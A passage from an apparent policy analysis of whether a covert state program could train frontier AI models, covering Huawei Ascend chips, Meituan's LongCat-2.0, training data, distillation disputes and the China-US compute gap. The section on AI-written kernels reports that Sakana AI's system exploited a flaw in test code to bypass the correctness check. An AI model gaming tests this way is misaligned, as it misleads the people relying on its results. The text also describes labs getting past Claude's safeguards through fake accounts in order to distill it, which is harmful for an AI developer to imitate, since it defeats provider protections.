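Huawei also chose the model's shape to fit the chip. Engineers simulated about 10,000 possible designs after checking the simulator against a real run on 128 chips. In simulation, the chosen design trained nearly 15% faster than an otherwise identical one with five more layers. A covert program would miss this gain if it copied a model designed for Nvidia chips. If it redesigned the model, it would have to test whether the new version still learned well.

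Huawei's results and DeepSeek's failure are compatible. Huawei knew its own chip, controlled the software and could adjust the model to suit both, while DeepSeek was using methods built for Nvidia chips. Huawei also sells these chips, so it had a reason to publish its successes. The two cases suggest that in 2025 the hardware could train a large model but the software was not yet ready for other companies to use.

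### Models of 2026 trained on domestic chips

In June 2026 an outsider, the Chinese food delivery company Meituan, announced a much larger run. The Next Web's *China’s Meituan says its new AI model was trained on domestic chips* quotes Meituan's claim to have trained and served the first trillion-parameter model on a domestic cluster of 50,000 chips. The model, LongCat-2.0, has 1.6 trillion parameters and uses about 48 billion of them for each token. Meituan's *LongCat-2.0* says that pre-training covered more than 35 trillion tokens and took millions of accelerator-days (one accelerator-day is one chip working for a day), and that engineers never had to return to an earlier checkpoint.

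| Model | Parameters | Chips | Utilization | Who reports it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangu Ultra | 135 billion | 8,192 Ascend | 43%, later 52% | Huawei |
| Pangu Ultra MoE | 718 billion | about 6,000 Ascend | 18.9%, later 30% | Huawei |
| LongCat-2.0 | 1.6 trillion | about 50,000, maker not named | not published | Meituan |

Anyone can download LongCat-2.0 and test what it can do, but this doesn't show which chips trained it. The only evidence for that is Meituan's own account, which says it used "AI ASIC superpods", or linked groups of specialized AI chips, but doesn't name the chip. XYZ Labs' *Meituan Trained a 1.6T-Parameter AI Model Without Nvidia GPUs* notes that many Chinese observers infer it was the Ascend 910C. Cunningham thinks the older 910B or something similar is likelier, because Meituan said its accelerators had less memory than an 80-gigabyte Nvidia H800. But a 910C combines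 two dies with 64 gigabytes each, so Meituan's description could fit either chip if it counted each die as an accelerator.

Cunningham tested whether the claim was physically plausible. Multiplying six by the active parameters and the number of tokens gives about 10²⁵ FLOP. At the 30% utilization that Huawei reported for Pangu Ultra MoE, and allowing for failures, this would take about 1.7 million accelerator-days, or 33 days on 50,000 chips. Cunningham concludes that the account is feasible and consistent, but Meituan has not published the run's duration, utilization or failure rate. The model scores well below the leading systems on independent benchmarks.

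If Meituan's account is right, a company that doesn't make chips has completed a training run three times the size of DeepSeek-V3's without Nvidia hardware. The run still needed a very large cluster, and Meituan could openly ask its suppliers for help.

It is less clear how much of its own training DeepSeek had moved to Ascend chips by 2026. It optimized V4 for Ascend, and Reuters reported that Ascend chips were used for some of the training, but Cunningham points out that nobody has said which stage. According to a leaked transcript of an investor meeting, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said the company had about 16,000 Huawei accelerators. Cunningham estimates that this many could handle DeepSeek's current inference and much of its post-training, but finds no proof that they were used to pre-train V4. The South China Morning Post also reported when V4 was released that leading Chinese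 models still depended on American chips for training.

### What DeepSeek has published

On September 30, 2026, DeepSeek released Ascend versions of software components it had earlier published for Nvidia chips. They include the TileLang compiler, matrix multiplication kernels (DeepGEMM), routines for sending data among many chips (DeepEP) and kernels for attention, the operation that lets a model relate distant parts of a text. DeepSeek says that every TileLang kernel it uses in training now has a fast Ascend counterpart (杨, 2026, *DeepSeek 开源华为昇腾基础组件*). TileLang produced most of the kernels that trained the V4 models, so these counterparts cover a large part of what a training run needs. DeepSeek also says that several components come close to the hardware's limits in key tests.

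Shan and Patel (2026), in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, describe the release as the product of a trade between Huawei, which needed a leading lab to prove its chips' worth, and DeepSeek, which had leading models but couldn't buy enough computing power. They call Huawei's software ecosystem mature and expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on it by 2028, or even 2027.

Shan and Patel's benchmarks of one Ascend 950PR show the kind of detail a kernel writer has to know. They measured how long the chip's cores waited for data from memory. The wait was about 134 nanoseconds when up to 18 blocks of work ran at once and 182 nanoseconds with 56. With 64 blocks it jumped to 391 nanoseconds, probably because the chip has 56 vector cores and the other eight blocks had to wait for a second round. A programmer who split a job into 64 parts instead of 56 could lose much of the chip's speed without seeing an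 error.

Huawei also sells the 950 in many variants, with different numbers of cores and amounts of memory, because only some of the parts it makes meet the full specification. Kernels tuned for one variant may need adjusting for another, and a hidden cluster built from whatever chips were available would need more of this work. Tests on a single chip can't show how well thousands of them train together, and DeepSeek's announcement covers components rather than a completed pre-training run.

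On December 1, DeepSeek published DeepInfer, the software it uses to serve its V4.1 Flash model on Huawei's Ascend 950 chips. TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) reports that over two hours, requests averaged about 98,000 tokens and the model typically began to answer in 277 milliseconds. 凤凰网's *DeepSeek开源华为昇腾推理代码* (2026) reports that 97% of the input was already in a cache, so the model would take longer to begin answering if the text were new.

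DeepInfer is inference code and contains no training system. A covert program could still use it to generate the attempts graded in reinforcement learning, produce synthetic data, or run AI systems that do research. An industry analyst quoted in *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code* (Chu, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, said small teams would no longer need to start from scratch on low-level optimization.

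### What half the utilization costs

The cost of poor software is easiest to see in a run of fixed size. Cunningham's estimate for LongCat-2.0 was 1.7 million accelerator-days at 30% utilization, so a cluster of 10,000 such chips would need 170 days for the same run. If the share of time lost to failures stays constant, the duration changes in inverse proportion to utilization:

*days = 170 × (10,000 ÷ chips) × (30% ÷ utilization)*

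| Utilization | Comparable case | Days on 10,000 chips | Chips needed to finish in 170 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52% | Pangu Ultra, after tuning | 98 | 5,800 |
| 30% | Pangu Ultra MoE, after tuning | 170 | 10,000 |
| 18.9% | Pangu Ultra MoE, before tuning | 270 | 15,900 |
| 15% | half the tuned rate | 340 | 20,000 |

Halving utilization from 30% to 15% therefore requires either another five and a half months or another 10,000 chips. The extra chips would make the site easier to find. Cunningham estimates that 16,000 of the newer 910Cs would draw about 23 megawatts, so 10,000 of them would draw about 14 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites can usually spot an unconcealed data center at 10 megawatts, which the extra chips alone would exceed.

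Cunningham thinks the final training run may account for a fifth or less of the computing needed to develop a model. On that assumption, the whole program would occupy the 10,000 chips for 2.3 years at 30% utilization and 4.7 years at 15%. The actual difference between these times would be smaller, because some of the other work is inference, which Ascend chips handle better than training.

Lower utilization would matter much less for a smaller training run. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP, the most the MIRI draft would allow, would take 17 days at 30% utilization and 34 days at 15%. Better training methods would also make up for the halved utilization in less than eight months, at the threefold yearly improvement assumed earlier, if the program had access to all of them.

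### Kernels written by AI

Kernel writing suits AI systems unusually well, because a computer can check each attempt against a slow but reliable version and measure its speed. Early results were mixed. In February 2025 the Tokyo company Sakana AI announced a system that wrote CUDA kernels with very large speed gains, then found that the system had exploited a flaw in the test code to bypass the correctness check. Three months later, Google DeepMind reported that its AlphaEvolve system had made a kernel used in training Gemini 23% faster, which cut the model's training time by 1%. That kernel ran on Google's own chips, so the approach also works on hardware other than Nvidia's.

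Language models have become much better programmers since then. Their remaining weakness on Ascend is probably due to a shortage of examples, since programmers have published far more code for CUDA than for Ascend C. DeepSeek's September release helps because it pairs each Ascend component with its Nvidia version, giving an AI system worked translations to imitate when it moves other kernels.

AI-written kernels would reduce a covert program's need for specialists more than its need for chips. Few people can write fast code for an unfamiliar processor, but a small team could now have a model draft the kernels and its own engineers check them. With an open-weight model, the team could do this without sending its code to an outside company. Work like AMD's, which took a group of experts nearly four weeks, is well suited to automation.

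Checking would then take up more of the team's time. Automatic tests catch a kernel's wrong answers only on the cases they include, and Nvidia's corrupted output came from a model width that the kernel's developers had not planned for. Rounding errors that build up over weeks and network faults that appear only on thousands of chips are hard to reproduce in a quick test. AI systems can help diagnose such problems, but someone still has to run the cluster long enough to find them.

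### How much of the barrier remains

For a Chinese program with experienced engineers, unfamiliar chips would now mainly reduce efficiency. According to Cunningham's figures, a GB300 has about five times the raw computing speed of an Ascend 950DT but delivers eight to ten times as much useful training. Lower utilization, slower communication and more failures therefore reduce the Ascend chip's useful training by roughly a further factor of 1.6 to 2. Inspectors who measure a program's chips in H100-equivalents have already accounted for lower raw speed, so they need to adjust only for this further loss. Some of the loss comes from the hardware, so better software can't remove all of it.

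For a team new to large training runs, multiplying this factor by the full loss from inexperience estimated earlier would count time lost to failures twice. The two problems would rarely occur together, because a state able to make advanced AI chips is likely to have people who can program them.

DeepSeek took more than a year to go from its failed run to a full set of Ascend training kernels, with Huawei's engineers helping throughout. A capable team that started from the published code might need two to six months to reach a stable run on several thousand chips. This is a guess, and Meituan's logs would help narrow it if the company published them. The delay would be longer on chips from smaller Chinese makers. Cunningham notes that these chips use different software, communication systems and number formats, so an operator can't simply add them to an Ascend cluster for a single run. A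 program that had hidden smuggled Nvidia chips would avoid these delays.

Like any other user, a covert team can download the publicly released code without telling Huawei or DeepSeek. In 2025 it would probably have needed Huawei's engineers on site, and they would have known about the project. A treaty can't recall code that is already public, but it could restrict later releases. Each new generation of chips and each new model design needs new kernels, so a program cut off from updates would gradually have to write more of them itself, unless AI systems could write them instead.

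## Where the training data would come from

A program with chips and working software still needs training data, and some kinds are much harder to get than others. Anyone can download enough text for pre-training, but a few companies own most of the best reinforcement learning environments and have to keep replacing them.

### Text and code for pre-training

The largest public text collections are about as big as the datasets that recent models trained on.

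| Public collection | Tokens | Model | Tokens used in pre-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| DCLM-Pool (unfiltered web text) | 240 trillion | Qwen3 | 36 trillion |
| RedPajama-V2 (web text) | 30 trillion | LongCat-2.0 | over 35 trillion |
| FineWeb (filtered web text) | 15 trillion | Llama 3 | 15.6 trillion |
| The Stack v2 (code) | about 0.9 trillion | DeepSeek-V3 | 14.8 trillion |

Most of the raw text is of little use. The researchers who assembled DCLM-Pool kept only 3.8 trillion of its 240 trillion tokens, less than 2%, for their own training set. Filtering text well takes skill, but several teams have published both their filters and the filtered text. Patel and Han's twelvefold saving in compute from newer data, described earlier, came entirely from public collections, so a covert program could get the same saving without paying for the data.

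A covert program would also need less text than the leading labs. Training compute is roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens, and a common rule from 2022 is to use about 20 tokens per parameter:

*tokens = 20 × √(training compute ÷ 120)*

A thousand H100s could perform 10²⁵ FLOP in a year, which by this rule requires 6 trillion tokens. Ten thousand H100s could use 18 trillion. Many developers now train on more tokens per parameter than this, because a smaller model is cheaper to run. But developers can also reuse text. Muennighoff and colleagues found in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) that up to four passes over the same text help almost as much as new text would.

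Getting this data leaves hardly any trace. FineWeb, a public collection of web text, takes up 44 terabytes, which fits on two or three large hard drives. So many people have downloaded it that one more download would not look suspicious to an investigator. A treaty could stop the publication of better collections, but it could not recall the existing ones.

### What a state already holds

A government can add text that private developers can't easily get. It can order domestic messaging services, forums and video platforms to hand over their archives. This matters most for languages that are scarce on the open web. Only about 5% of the pages in Common Crawl are in Chinese, so Chinese platforms probably hold a lot of text that public collections lack. Private messages are short and repetitive, though, and a model would learn little about science or programming from them. Engineering records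 and source code from state-owned companies would be far more useful per token.

Books are another large source. Google said in 2019 that it had scanned more than 40 million of them. At 100,000 tokens each, a library of that size would hold 4 trillion tokens, about a quarter of DeepSeek-V3's training data.

Copyright would hardly restrain a state. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to authors and publishers over roughly half a million pirated books. But a government can change the law, ignore it or rely on an exemption. In the United States, a copyright owner whose work the federal government uses without permission can sue for compensation but can't stop the use. If the dataset were secret, the owner wouldn't know to sue.

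States also gather data abroad. According to Lohn, China buys compiled data from vendors and intercepts traffic that passes through its telecommunications networks. Most of this data probably describes people and organizations, which makes it more useful for espionage than for teaching a model to reason.

The engineers who know how to clean all this text mostly work for companies. McFaul and Bresnick note in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* that commercial labs, not the government, appear to build China's most capable models. A secret state project would therefore have to bring these engineers to the archives or send them the data. Staff at the platform would notice a transfer of hundreds of terabytes, but foreign inspectors would probably learn of it only from an informant. A state that mainly rents out data centers has few platforms of its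 own to draw on, but this would matter little because the public collections already cover what a first model needs.

### Synthetic data

Developers add to their training data by having a model write more text. One method is to rephrase good documents in several styles, so that the next model trains on the same facts in different words. When Moonshot tested this for Kimi K2, a model trained ten times on the original text scored 23.8% on a test of factual knowledge, while one trained once on each of ten rephrased versions scored 28.9%. Another method is to generate problems, have a model attempt each one many times, and keep only the attempts that a program can confirm are correct, such as code that passes its tests.

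The second method works well in mathematics and programming, but much less well where software cannot check the answers. Rephrasing adds no facts beyond those the source and the writing model already contain, and it can add errors. Repeatedly training models on model output can also degrade them. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Nature, 2024), Shumailov and colleagues trained each generation of models on the previous one's output and found that rare facts and phrasings gradually disappeared. Gerstgrasser and colleagues showed the same year that the decline largely stops if each generation also trains on the original human text, which a program with a copy of the public web can easily arrange.

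Generating synthetic data takes computing power. A model uses about two FLOP per active parameter for each token it generates. DeepSeek-V3 has 37 billion active parameters, so a trillion tokens from it would take 7.4 × 10²² FLOP. If the chips reach 10% of their peak speed, a plausible rate for generating text, 1,000 H100s would need nine days. The work would happen entirely inside the hidden site, so nobody outside would have a record of it.

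### Distillation and the accusations against Chinese labs

Developers routinely distill their own large models into smaller ones. The disputes of 2025 and 2026 concern Chinese companies that trained on the outputs of American models without permission.

The accusations of distillation began with DeepSeek's R1. The US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party judged in April 2025 that DeepSeek had very probably copied American models in this way. OpenAI told the committee that DeepSeek employees had bypassed its safeguards to extract reasoning, and that R1's reasoning resembled that of OpenAI's models in structure and phrasing. In February 2026 OpenAI added that most of the unauthorized distillation it saw came from China, and some from Russia. That September it accused Moonshot of widespread distillation (Ruberry 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*).

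Anthropic has published the most figures. It named three Chinese labs in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) and seven in its *Threat intelligence report September 2026*. An exchange here is one request to Claude and its reply.

| Company | Exchanges reported in February | Exchanges reported in September |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | not named | 151 million, May to July |
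| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million in 14 days |
| MiniMax | 13 million | no count |
| Zhipu | not named | 3.4 million in 17 days |
| Xiaomi | not named | 400,000 in 20 days |
| SenseTime | not named | no count |

In June, Anthropic told US senators that Alibaba had made nearly 29 million exchanges since April through 25,000 fake accounts, according to *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (Constantin, 2026). The September figure is five times higher, but it covers a partly later period.

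In September, three American security agencies went further in a joint advisory on distillation (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026). They named six firms, said the Chinese government was probably aware, and called distillation the core of the firms' development strategy. They also called DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the value of the data. DeepSeek itself had said that the figure covered only the final run and excluded earlier research.

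Parts of the agencies' evidence are inconsistent. The agencies list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. But OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, after that period and many months after V3 and R1 first came out. The agencies' list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI published for anyone to download.

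DeepSeek denied part of the charge in 2025, while Nature was reviewing its paper on R1. It told the reviewers that R1 had not learned from reasoning examples produced by OpenAI's models, but that its base model had trained on web pages, some of which would have contained AI-written text. Alibaba had not answered a request for comment when Chen and Zhang (2026) reported on the June letter in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, an article for the state-run Global Times. They quoted Tian Feng, a former research dean at SenseTime, who called distillation a widely used technique and the accusation an attempt to hold China back.

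China's commerce ministry called the American claims groundless. According to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), a spokesperson said that companies everywhere distill, that some American firms have disclosed distilling many Chinese models, and that China would retaliate if Washington used the issue to suppress its companies. The ministry defended the practice more than it disputed the particular numbers. Anthropic and OpenAI compete with the accused firms, and Anthropic campaigns for export controls. But Anthropic's reports contain specific details that would be hard to invent, such as request data that matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff.

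How far distillation explains the Chinese models' quality is much less certain. The agencies infer its importance from its scale and sophistication. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) points out that the disclosures don't measure its role in China's AI sector as a whole. If an exchange averages 2,000 tokens, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would total about 300 billion tokens, less than 1% of Qwen3's pre-training data. Even if the exchanges were ten times as long, the total would be less than 10%. Distillation on this scale can shape post-training, but it can't replace the trillions of tokens and months of computing that pre-training requires.

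### What a student model gains

A student model can learn a stronger model's way of working from surprisingly little data. In 2025, DeepSeek trained an open model with 32 billion parameters on about 800,000 examples, most of them worked solutions from its stronger model R1, and the student solved 73% of the problems in a difficult mathematics competition. DeepSeek also trained the same starting model with large-scale reinforcement learning, in which the model has to discover how to reason for itself. That took more computing power, and the model solved only 47% of the problems.

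That explains why the Chinese labs targeted Claude's reasoning, coding and use of software tools. Anthropic reports that in its own experiments, distillation produced large gains in these areas with fewer exchanges than the labs collected. The student does not inherit the teacher's safeguards, and Anthropic found that it can become more capable in dangerous areas of biology and hacking even when the examples contain little about either, because better reasoning helps across subjects.

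Knowledge transfers less well. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande and colleagues trained small open models on ChatGPT's answers in 2023. Human raters at first thought these models were nearly as good as ChatGPT, but closer tests showed that the models had learned its confident style and few of its facts. The models improved much more when the researchers started from a better base model. Its quality depends on pre-training, which requires chips.

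Distillation also leaves the student model behind its teacher. The student is trained only on answers to questions someone asked the teacher, and it seldom learns to do what the teacher can't. Its developer doesn't find out how the teacher was trained. To go further, the developer needs reinforcement learning on its own tasks, although a strong model can help with this too. According to Anthropic, Alibaba used Claude to help build reinforcement learning environments, and Zhipu used it to write tasks, supply solutions and grade other models' answers.

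Querying a foreign company's model would be risky for a covert program. Anthropic traced DeepSeek's accounts to individual researchers, and it caught MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic launched a new Claude model during that campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. The company that provides the queried model can therefore see what a lab is working on and roughly when. Some of the September cases revealed even more. DeepSeek passed its customers' requests to Claude without telling them, and the requests contained live passwords for a Russian government database.

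An open-weight teacher avoids these problems because it runs on the program's own chips. At the rate worked out above, 1,000 H100s would take about three days to produce 300 billion tokens. The teacher would be weaker, though, since the best open models are some months behind the best closed ones. That lag is a modest handicap if the program is trying to catch up, but a serious one if it is trying to lead.

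### Expert-written tasks and reinforcement learning environments

Post-training now depends on the kind of data that is hardest to download. An environment for training an office assistant, for example, needs a working copy of the software, realistic files, a task that is difficult but possible, and a grader that can't be fooled. Professionals write many of these tasks. A lawyer might draft a contract with a hidden flaw, along with a marking scheme for whether the model found the flaw and fixed it properly.

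Supplying training data to AI developers has become a large business. Reuters reported that Surge AI, one such supplier, took in more than $1 billion in 2024, compared with Scale AI's $870 million. Mercor, which hires out specialists, said in October 2025 that it paid them $85 an hour on average and more than $1.5 million a day in total. In September 2025, The Information reported that Anthropic's leaders had discussed spending over $1 billion on training environments within a year. A researcher whom Epoch AI interviewed in early 2026 had mostly seen prices of $200 to $2,000 for a single task. The market has probably grown since.

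A state could easily afford this. Ten thousand tasks at $1,000 each would cost $10 million, while 10,000 H100s cost roughly $300 million. Labor is a tighter limit. If a good task takes a specialist 20 hours, 10,000 tasks take 200,000 hours, or about 100 people working for a year. That is about the size of the core team of a program following the frontier, estimated earlier at 50 to 200 people. The specialists wouldn't need to know what the tasks were for, but many would guess, because plenty of professionals have already done this kind of work for AI companies.

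The leading labs publish few of their tasks, and they continually replace them because tasks go out of date as models learn to solve them. A stolen collection would therefore help for one or two generations of models and then lose much of its value.

Public substitutes are best for programming. In 2025 SWE-smith automatically created 50,000 repair tasks by planting faults in 128 free software projects, whose existing tests served as graders. Nothing comparable exists for most professions, where a grader has to capture an expert's judgment. A covert program that mainly wants AI systems to write code and run experiments is therefore better placed than one that wants an all-round model. A state with a leading lab already has a recent stock of private environments, so the shortage would mostly affect states without such a lab.

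These tasks may be the scarcest data of all. DeepSeek credits them with essentially all of V4.1-Flash's improvement in post-training, which supports that view. The main reason to doubt it is that AI systems now write much of the material, and the human share could shrink quickly.

### What a secret model can't learn from users

A public model brings in new data every day. Its developer can see what users want, where the model fails and how users correct it, and coding assistants record entire working sessions. The Chinese labs seem to value such records highly. Anthropic found that DeepSeek, Moonshot and Xiaomi had fed conversations with their own users into Claude and trained on its answers. Anthropic suspects that Xiaomi offered and then extended a free trial of one model partly to gather developers' sessions. Xiaomi also had Claude reconstruct the developers' working environments from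 the transcripts, which produced new training tasks.

A secret model has no public users whose conversations could be used to train it. Its developers could use logs from a declared chatbot in the same country, but these show another model's mistakes. A few thousand cleared officials could try the model out, but then a few thousand more people would know it exists. The lack of public users would matter most for a general assistant. If the goal is a model that does AI research, the program's own engineers are the right users, and their daily work would supply the most relevant sessions.

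### Guarding data and watching who buys it

The data that Scher would keep from spreading includes high-quality reinforcement learning environments. Tighter security would slow a covert program at the start, but Scher notes that it gives no continuing assurance that the program hasn't advanced by other means. Environments are harder to leak than algorithmic ideas because nobody can memorize them, but they are easier to steal than skills.

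Model outputs are harder to guard, since companies sell them. Anthropic now shows users a summary of Claude's reasoning instead of the original and asks suspicious customers to prove their identity. It also tries to link fake accounts to the organization behind them, so it can ban them together. When it banned one set of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another set. The NSA, CISA and FBI advise companies to share what they see with each other and to subtly degrade their models' answers when they suspect distillation.

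When defenses are uneven, distillers mostly switch to less protected models. Anthropic reports that Zhipu gave up trying to extract hacking skills from Fable, Anthropic's best public model, and turned to an older Claude model and another American company's model because their safeguards were weaker. A treaty would therefore need every provider of a strong model to meet the same standard. Withholding a model from the general public works better, as Anthropic has done with its Mythos models, against which it has seen no distillation attempts.

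Lohn testified that it is uncertain whether American laws on computer fraud, copyright or economic espionage cover distillation. The House committee wants Congress to treat it as industrial espionage. An agreement between states could define distillation and require providers to report large distillation campaigns to the verification body.

Distillation leaves fairly distinctive signs. Anthropic describes tens of thousands of near-identical prompts about one narrow skill, sent from hundreds of accounts that share payment methods and timing. But ordinary companies would keep distilling under most treaties, and a covert program's traffic would look much like theirs. A provider can tell that somebody is collecting training data, and can sometimes identify them, but it can't tell which chips will use the data.

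Bulk purchases of training data could also point to a hidden project. Verifiers could ask the firms that sell expert tasks, environments and transcripts to identify their customers and report large orders from buyers with no visible product. The September cases show why identifying customers matters. SenseTime bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors, and Anthropic believes that MiniMax set up a shell company, with no obvious link to it, to resell access to American models and collect the exchanges. Customer checks would work best against states that must buy data abroad. They would work less well against China, which has its own data suppliers, who would report to their own government first.

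### Proving what a model was trained on

For declared models, inspectors could check the data directly. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud proposed a way to do this in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023). The developer hands over a transcript of the training run, containing the training data in order, the settings and a series of saved checkpoints. It commits to these files in advance with digital fingerprints so that it can't alter them later. The inspector then repeats a few randomly chosen stretches of training and checks that each leads from one checkpoint to the next, allowing for small differences caused by hardware.

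Repeating the whole run would take too much computation, so the method adds a test that needs less. A model predicts text it has just trained on slightly better than text it hasn't seen yet. If the transcript is accurate, each checkpoint should show this effect for the data listed just before it. If the developer secretly substituted other data, the checkpoints would show the wrong pattern. But the test can miss small additions, and a small set of well-chosen examples can matter a great deal in post-training. The inspector also has to see the data and the model, which companies regard as their most valuable secrets.

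Zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method, might let inspectors confirm that a training calculation was done correctly without seeing its inputs. Abbaszadeh and colleagues built such a system for neural networks in 2024, but it took 15 minutes to prove a single training step for a model with 10 million parameters. Frontier models are more than ten thousand times larger and take hundreds of thousands of steps to train. Scher judges that methods like Choi's need further research before inspectors can use them.

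If they did work, a treaty could set rules about data as well as chips. Scher suggests, for example, that a treaty might limit code to 5% of a declared model's training data, to keep the model from becoming good at AI research, or might limit synthetic text. Inspectors would then have to sort the verified data into permitted and forbidden kinds, but software for detecting AI-written text makes many mistakes.

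None of this applies to a training run on hidden compute, because nobody would give the verifier a transcript of it. A verifier who obtained the finished model through a raid or a leak could still test whether it had learned from a particular company's outputs, if the company had watermarked them. Sander and colleagues showed in 2024 that when a provider adds a faint statistical watermark to its model's text, another model trained on that text picks up detectable traces, even when the marked text is only 5% of the training data. Testing whether a model was trained on a given unmarked document is much less reliable, and for large models trained on each text only once or twice, the usual methods do little better than guessing.

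## What developers short of chips, and developers rich in them, have achieved

For several years, Chinese AI labs have had skilled people but too few chips, while Meta and some governments have had plenty of chips but still fallen behind. Comparing them is the closest thing to an experiment on whether a shortage of chips or of other inputs, such as talent, limits developers more. The comparison is rough because the shortages were not random and the developers differ in many other ways.

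### The chip shortage in China

American export controls have kept Nvidia's best chips from Chinese buyers since 2022. McFaul and Bresnick note that in December 2025 the US government opened a way to license sales of an older model, the H200. But Chinese chipmakers can't make up the rest of the shortfall. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) expect Huawei to produce about 4% as much computing power as Nvidia. David Feith of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, cites a lower estimate, that Huawei's output in 2026 will be 1% to 2% of the American total.

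Huawei's data center at Horinger in Inner Mongolia is one of the largest in China. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite images of its cooling equipment and data on chip sales to estimate that it runs about 113,000 Ascend chips, equivalent to 81,000 H100s (90% interval 36,000 to 141,000). That is about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data center, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, with a range of 3% to 12% across the interval. They found only two other Chinese sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) puts the site's capital cost at $6.4 billion and projects that it will reach 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028.

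Chinese companies make up part of the shortfall by renting chips abroad. The Russian technology site ServerNews, citing the South China Morning Post, reports that they can remotely use about a million H100-equivalents in 2026 and will have 2.8 million by the end of 2027. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) concludes that Chinese frontier training still relies largely on recent foreign chips, which the labs access through partners outside China.

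Dan Wang estimates in the Hoover Institution's *America and China* that the United States has about seven times as much total computing capacity as China. Parrack (2026) estimates in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that it has nine times as much, but that a leading American lab has only about 3.5 times as much compute as its Chinese counterpart.

DeepSeek may be worse off than that. According to minutes of an investor meeting in mid-2026, its founder, Liang Wenfeng, said it had the equivalent of about 20,000 Nvidia H-series chips, most of them delivered in the previous two months. According to the same minutes, he said DeepSeek had achieved results comparable to the American leaders' with about a twentieth of their computing power. Zhang, in *DeepSeek Founder Says China’s Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources*, notes that neither Liang nor the company has confirmed the minutes.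 But Fortune (2026) reports that DeepSeek suspended its next fundraising partly because the published remarks had frustrated Liang, which suggests that at least some of them are genuine.

The figure of 20,000 is hard to reconcile with SemiAnalysis's January 2025 estimate that DeepSeek and its parent hedge fund had access to about 50,000 Nvidia chips of the H100's generation. That estimate may be too high, or Liang may have stressed the shortage to investors whose money would buy more chips.

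### What the published costs leave out

DeepSeek trained V3 in about two months on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China with slower connections between chips. The $5.6 million figure that the American agencies called misleading is 2.8 million chip-hours multiplied by an assumed rent of $2 an hour. DeepSeek later reported in Nature that turning V3 into R1 took 512 H800s and another $294,000. Both figures leave out data, earlier research, salaries and the price of the chips. At $30,000 each, 2,048 chips would cost about $60 million.

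A figure of $4.6 million for training Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking circulated in late 2025. Moonshot said the figure was not official, and that training costs are hard to state because so much of the spending goes on research and experiments. Alibaba and Zhipu have not given comparable figures for their main models, but Zhipu's share prospectus lists research spending of 2.2 billion yuan, or about $300 million, in 2024, most of it for computing. That total is more than 50 times DeepSeek's figure for V3, and a better guide to the cost of a year of competitive development. Alibaba's budget is far larger. Chan told the House committee that Alibaba planned to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, though Microsoft alone had spent about $80 billion in 2025.

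The final training run needs fewer chips than the size of the American data centers suggests. Cunningham estimates that Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026, took about 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, assuming it trained on as much text as LongCat-2.0. At 30% utilization, Horinger could do that in 12 days, and a hidden cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents could do it in about three months. The hidden cluster would need 15 months for the whole development program if the final run is a fifth of the total. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) likewise argues that export controls affect a whole industry more than they affect any one training run.

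### How far the Chinese models lag

In the most careful public measurement, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 on nine benchmarks in five fields. It fitted a statistical model that estimates each AI system's ability and each task's difficulty together, much as examiners do with students and questions. V4 Pro came out at the level of GPT-5, about eight months behind the best American models.

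The benchmarks DeepSeek chose for its own report made V4 Pro look only about two months behind. On mathematics competitions, it scored within three points of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. It did much worse on two tests whose questions are not public, scoring 44% against 78% on rewriting software in another programming language and 46% against 79% on abstract puzzles. CAISI belongs to a rival government, but it committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results and reproduced one of DeepSeek's own scores to check its setup.

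Kimi K3 was further behind at hacking in a joint British and American test (NIST, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). It scored 32.2% overall, compared with an average of 76.2% for the top American models (Shen, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, 2026).

Another benchmark suggests near parity between Chinese and American models. 凤凰网's *DeepSeek新模型V4.1 Flash发力，中美顶尖AI模型跑分差距缩至3%* (2026) reports Bloomberg Intelligence's calculation that the gap between the two countries' top models on LiveBench, a general test, shrank from 15% early in the year to 3% in September. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 and Anthropic's best model 83.4. But scores converge as a test becomes easier for every leading model, and only three of LiveBench's top 15 models were Chinese.

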